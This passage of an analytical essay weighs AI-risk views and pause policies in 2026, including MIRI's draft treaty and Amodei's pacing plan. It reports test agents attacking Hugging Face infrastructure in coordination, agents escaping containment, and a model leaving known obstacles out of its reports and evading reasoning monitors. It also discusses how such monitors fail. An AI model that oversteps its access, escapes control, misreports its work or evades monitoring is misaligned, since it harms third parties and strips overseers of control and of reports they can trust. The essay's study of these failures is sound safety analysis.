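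OpenAI has offered several kinds of evidence that its new safeguards would help. For example, it says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. No such monitor was running on those tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring techniques using lessons from this same incident, so detecting it afterwards is easier than detecting the next one.

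The escape of 20 September is a better test because it was a new event. Containment failed again, but if California's account is right, detection took minutes, compared with more than a week in July. This part of the account is more credible because the state has no reason to flatter OpenAI.

OpenAI also measured how often models attacked infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software instead of the test setup, and found that the rate could be more than 100 times lower. If each of the 700 attackers had been 100 times less likely to join, about seven would have joined. The attack depended on pooled work, so seven agents would have found it much harder to carry out. But a single agent had started the main message board, so even a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk when a company runs tens of thousands of copies.

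The July incident has since become part of routine testing. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, includes a test of whether the model avoids a tempting shortcut while working on difficult ExploitGym problems. This is the kind of learning Barak expects, as long as good behaviour on the test carries over to other situations.

There is some evidence that good behaviour in tests carries over to real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how a test works. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what we would expect if they were faking good behaviour in the tests. Models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in real use. However, the study covered ordinary use, where a model has no opportunity to seize power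 and little to gain by waiting for one.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Thezvi thought that such monitoring would soon have little value where it matters most, though monitors that also see a model's actions could still catch particular escape attempts.

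That last result is the most worrying one for the continuous view. Since July, OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of written reasoning more visibly than any other safeguard, and it now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. If models get better at evading the monitoring as they become more capable, developers will have to replace it at about the time they need it most. OpenAI has written that more capable systems can become harder to monitor and that nobody can assume safety work will keep pace.

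### Predictions and record

| Question | Continuous view | All-or-nothing view | Record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will people see failures they can survive? | Yes, many | Quite possibly | Yes, at several companies, but OpenAI took weeks to understand the worst one |
| Will the harm grow by degrees? | Yes, as AIs gain ability | Perhaps, until AIs can hide their aims | One agent's failed attempt in May came before an attack by 700 in July |
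| Will developers act? | Yes, in time for later models | Too little, because rivals are close | OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a release; Anthropic also suspended some work |
| Will repairs last? | Often enough to build on | Not on much stronger systems | July's repair lasted a day; another agent escaped in September |
| Will tests and monitoring keep up? | Yes, with continual work | No, once AIs can evade them | OpenAI detected the September escape quickly, but GPT-6.2 Astra recognises tests more often |

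The dates in the table make the growth in harm look clearer than it is. Between May and July, OpenAI also changed the tasks and the number of agents it ran together, so the agents' greater ability may explain only part of the difference.

The repairs failed with systems much weaker than the ones Yudkowsky and Soares worry about, so the failures don't particularly support the all-or-nothing view. The July repair failed the next day, against models of about the same strength, and a configuration error let the September agent out. These failures are better evidence that developers are careless or overstretched than that AI ability jumps suddenly at some point. Barak's view allows that developers may waste chances in this way.

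There has also been little time to learn. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a stronger model, four months after the attack on Hugging Face, before a six-month round of repair like the one in the earlier example could have finished. Next year it could again release a stronger model before such a repair is complete.

### Failures that people could survive

None of these agents could have killed everyone or taken control of a country, so a mistake in the response would not have led to either outcome. Hugging Face replaced stolen login credentials, and OpenAI shut down its models and rebuilt its systems. By then, many of the agents had stopped running and the attack had died down, but OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible. An AI that could keep itself running on other people's computers would not have stopped when its test ended.

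The agents were also impatient, like the crooks in the comparison with Bob. They wanted to pass a test within days and crashed a shared service while trying. An AI that wanted lasting power would have a reason to avoid small break-ins. Investigators could also read these agents' reasoning, including their doubts about whether their actions were allowed. An AI that had learned to keep its aims out of what it writes might leave no such record.

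Even a perfect response in 2026 would therefore not have tested Yudkowsky's fatal case. A poor response is more informative, because containing agents that aim only to score points on a test should be easier than containing an AI that plans to escape for good. A company that can't yet reliably do the easier task has little reason to expect success at the harder one.

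## A global halt or a slower pace

After the break-ins of 2026, more people asked how humanity could change course without leaving the job to one laboratory. Critch had tried to answer that question four years earlier in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, using the example of an "AI immune system". In this example, the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a worldwide network of emitters uses non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses to shut down any hardware that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters, others built them and various states installed them on their own territory.

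Critch left aside whether the immune system would be enough to make the world safe, since he was interested in how people would get there. He thought the piecemeal route was safer because it wouldn't change the whole world at once. He didn't predict that it would succeed, but he expected it to be more feasible, even though it needs a lot of coordination, because nobody would have to fear a small group with drastic plans for everyone else.

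Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would inflict on countries that refused. He wrote that until Critch was less vague, nobody could tell whether the proposal was less scary than burning all GPUs.

Other commenters raised practical problems. One believed that such a pulse still needs an explosive charge, which would make each emitter a kind of missile. A false alarm could then launch one from the United States at a suspected AI in China. Another argued that computers would have to do most of the monitoring, and that a program complex enough to recognise a rogue AI would probably be complex enough for the AI to hack.

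Yudkowsky's questions are fair, and they apply to any plan for slowing or stopping AI, including plans from his own side. Supporters of such a plan should be able to say who would act, what they would enforce, and what would end the acute risk period.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Two months after the book came out, four of their colleagues at MIRI proposed that governments prevent this through a coalition led by the United States and China (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The two countries would form a council to govern the agreement and could later admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest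 Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The main limit would cap the training of any model at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anything smaller would need neither. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum, so nobody could train a new model on that scale, though people could still use existing ones.

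To enforce the limit, intelligence agencies and police would track down existing AI chips, and inspectors would check what people used them for. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 16 would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

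Limits set at those numbers protect only while training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and somebody with 16 chips could train it in a week without needing permission. A single discovery can also bring much of that gain at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed to about a seventh.

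The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check what those people are working on.

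The coalition would first use export controls, diplomacy and sanctions against countries that break the rules or refuse to join. If those failed, its members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work. Scher and colleagues don't list these means in their summary, but they compare a superintelligence built outside the agreement to a mass thermonuclear exchange and write that governments must treat it accordingly. That presumably includes attacking a data centre, which answers Yudkowsky's question about violence and is as scary as he said the answer would be.

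The halt would have no fixed end date. Governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems, experts agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and there were strong controls on misuse. A single, globally monitored project could then continue cautiously. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions open and think the halt could last decades.

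They also leave the chips in existence, so that people can keep using today's AI. A country that broke the agreement might therefore need little time to build a superintelligence, whereas it might need a decade or more if governments had scrapped the chips and the factories that make them. In this respect the draft is milder than burning all GPUs but less secure.

The draft may already be out of date. It is meant to stop development before AI can automate AI research, because after that point governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, mainly because AI could increasingly help build its successors. If he is right, an agreement would now need more intrusive inspections than Scher and colleagues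 designed.

### When a delay is pivotal

Under Yudkowsky's guarded definition, a halt is not always a pivotal act. In his card-game analogy, stopping the deal for thirty years would not be pivotal if the players then resumed with the same deck. But Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts includes a way to prevent all hostile superintelligences, even temporarily. So a delay can count if there is also a way to use the extra time.

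In the 2022 discussions, one writer's usual example of a pivotal act was delaying AGI by ten years and solving alignment in the meantime. Another preferred a delay that could last as long as necessary, because people who promise to do something very new within a fixed number of years are so often wrong. MIRI's halt is also open-ended. It would be pivotal if it held and the research succeeded, but nobody could know that when governments signed it.

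The halt is closer to what Critch wanted than to a laboratory's secret plan, because many states would carry it out, each on its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. On this question MIRI and Critch now differ less than the 2022 argument suggests. But the halt still depends on the United States and China each deciding to join, since a hundred other countries could achieve very little without them.

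A halt also restricts the research it is meant to make time for. Alignment researchers could keep studying today's models, but nobody could train a more capable one to see whether their methods still worked. That would be a much greater loss to someone like Barak, who expects lessons from each generation of models to apply to the next, than to people who think experience with weaker systems won't carry over.

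### An extra year or two

Amodei wants to slow development without stopping it. Employees of AI companies had issued a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, and in September he used the same phrase for a plan in three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
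2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some of this would need government support, because it might otherwise be illegal for competitors to coordinate.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so studying alignment on them would have taught researchers little. He wrote that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on alignment.

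Arguing for a slower pace applies the continuous view to policy. Suppose AI would otherwise reach the critical level in a year, and each round of repair takes six months. Two extra years would raise the number of rounds from two to six. Yudkowsky could answer that all six would be on models that can't yet take over the world, so alignment would remain untested on a model that can.

In the earlier threshold example, the value of extra time depends on where people expect the threshold to be. Suppose two more years raise the total useful alignment work from 20 units to 30. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the chance of success rises by ten percentage points. If people are fairly sure that it is near 100, the chance rises by between one and two in a million. At the same rate of progress, a sixteen-year halt would raise the total from 20 to 100, which would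 increase the chance of success by 50 percentage points even for people who expect the threshold to be near 100. They could therefore consider two years nearly worthless and sixteen years essential.

Delay might also let many people die whom AI could have saved. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose advanced AI could prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, and each year of delay postpones this by a year. Each year of delay then leads to 30 million deaths that AI could have prevented. With eight billion people alive, delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points per year. Someone who puts the whole risk at 5 percent could accept at most about 13 years of delay, and only if that removed all of the risk. This calculation counts only people alive now, and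 including future generations would justify a longer delay.

MIRI's team sees more value in short delays than the distant threshold would suggest. Scher and colleagues write that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though it might also be too short. But they warn that waiting makes a later halt harder, because chips spread and governments may build secret data centres. So two years of slower progress would be worth less to them if chip production continued at full speed.

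China limits how far American companies can slow down alone. A gain of one or two years is more than the six-month lead over China that Scher and colleagues assumed in 2025. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and by making it harder to steal or copy models. American companies have more room to slow down if the lead is now longer, as some commentators believe. Otherwise, most of the one or two years would have to come from an agreement with China, which is the hardest of Amodei's steps.

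### Six generations and a canyon

Amodei made parts of the plan more specific on 30 November, when he called for legislation that would cover only the leading companies. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable. Except for safety work, developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

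Amodei would also stop developers from training or deploying models beyond certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match. He gave no figures for those levels, leaving an agency to set them. So the plan now has a better account of what governments would enforce, but it still lacks a clear condition for ending the acute risk period.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this almost too inadequate for words. He supposed, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would follow once AI began to improve itself, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days. The waits in Amodei's proposed law would total 12 to 18 months, close to the time he asked for in September. But a wait would delay the next model by less than its full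 length, because human researchers and older models could keep working on it.

Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver can barely see their own hand. He first thought Amodei was suggesting slowing to 50 km/h, but after the second essay he thought 85 was more accurate. He thinks the driver has to stop the car.

Whether slowing AI development is enough depends on how early developers can detect danger, just as a safe driving speed depends on how far ahead the driver can see. On a dry road, allowing a second to react, a car needs about 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h, 63 metres from 85 and 28 metres from 50. A driver who can see only 40 metres ahead can stop before a cliff edge at 50 but not at 85, and one who can't see at all is safe only if the car stands still. Amodei's plan therefore relies on tests that show a dangerous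 ability or a hidden aim early enough for the developer to react, and these tests become less reliable when models recognise them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei considers a full stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

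In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wanted Dario Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. This is the right question. If China joined and inspectors could verify its compliance, Amodei's first objection would largely disappear. The benefits of AI would be a reason to keep the pause short. His case against any pause would then rest mainly on the belief that developers can build AI safely. According to thezvi, the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes this or how he would find out that he was wrong.

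### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also restrain one another without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear powers. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if necessary, go as far as bombing data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter each state from trying.

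With deterrence, it is clear who would act and how, since rival governments would do the enforcing with weapons they already have. But they would be enforcing a balance of power rather than a safety standard, so two states could both comply, advance at the same speed and build misaligned AIs at about the same time. Deterrence might make governments more willing to negotiate, but it would not end the acute risk period by itself.

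The main objection is that a state can't easily tell when to attack, because AI progress isn't as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. If AI improves by small steps, a rival can get close to superintelligence without taking any single step that looks worth a war. If it improves suddenly, the attack comes too late. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a system will gain dangerous abilities, and that a major improvement in methods might give little warning. A nervous government might also bomb a harmless project.

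MIRI's coalition might use force against the same data centres, but inspectors would first have looked at the chips, and members would have a procedure for settling disputes before anyone attacked. Deterrence needs much less trust, so it is easier to begin but more likely to go wrong by mistake.

### Promises and laws

Several of these ideas became commitments during 2026, most of them voluntary. In February, however, Anthropic weakened an earlier commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor (February 2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Rivals are usually close behind, so the new condition excuses the company from pausing in the situation it is most likely to face, although a lone pause would achieve little in that situation.

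Outside evaluation has gone further. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's offer to let evaluators in. Six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, with privileges like those of employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. thezvi thought neither company had fully kept its word, because both have intellectual property to protect and find full access expensive and annoying. Even with full access, evaluators can only report what they see, so someone else has to stop the work.

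Elon Musk endorsed pacing too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back new abilities from the public. Holding them back would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove most of it. It also would not slow an AI that was helping to build its successor inside the company.

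Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto wrote in the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump had refused a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and protect American dominance. Chinese officials have some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei asks them to cooperate on safety while asking Washington to restrict their supply of chips.

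Both governments took small steps in late September, when they agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scher and colleagues would begin with confidence-building measures of this kind, but neither country accepted a limit on training. Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

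The biggest voluntary sacrifice came with Amodei's second essay. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and has found and corrected more than 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay counts against the prediction that competition makes any slowdown impossible, since Anthropic acted without waiting for its rivals. But six weeks is at most an eighth of the year or two he asked for, and he described the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

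Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough, since one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than he does. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Unlike MIRI's draft, a permanent ban needs no condition for ending it, but governments would have to enforce it forever, and a national law applies only to people working within that country's jurisdiction.

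Punto Informatico thought that AI legislation might have a better chance in the new Congress, where the Democrats have a majority, though Trump can veto it. Even if he signed such a law, competitors abroad could still catch up with American companies within months, a problem Scher and colleagues described.
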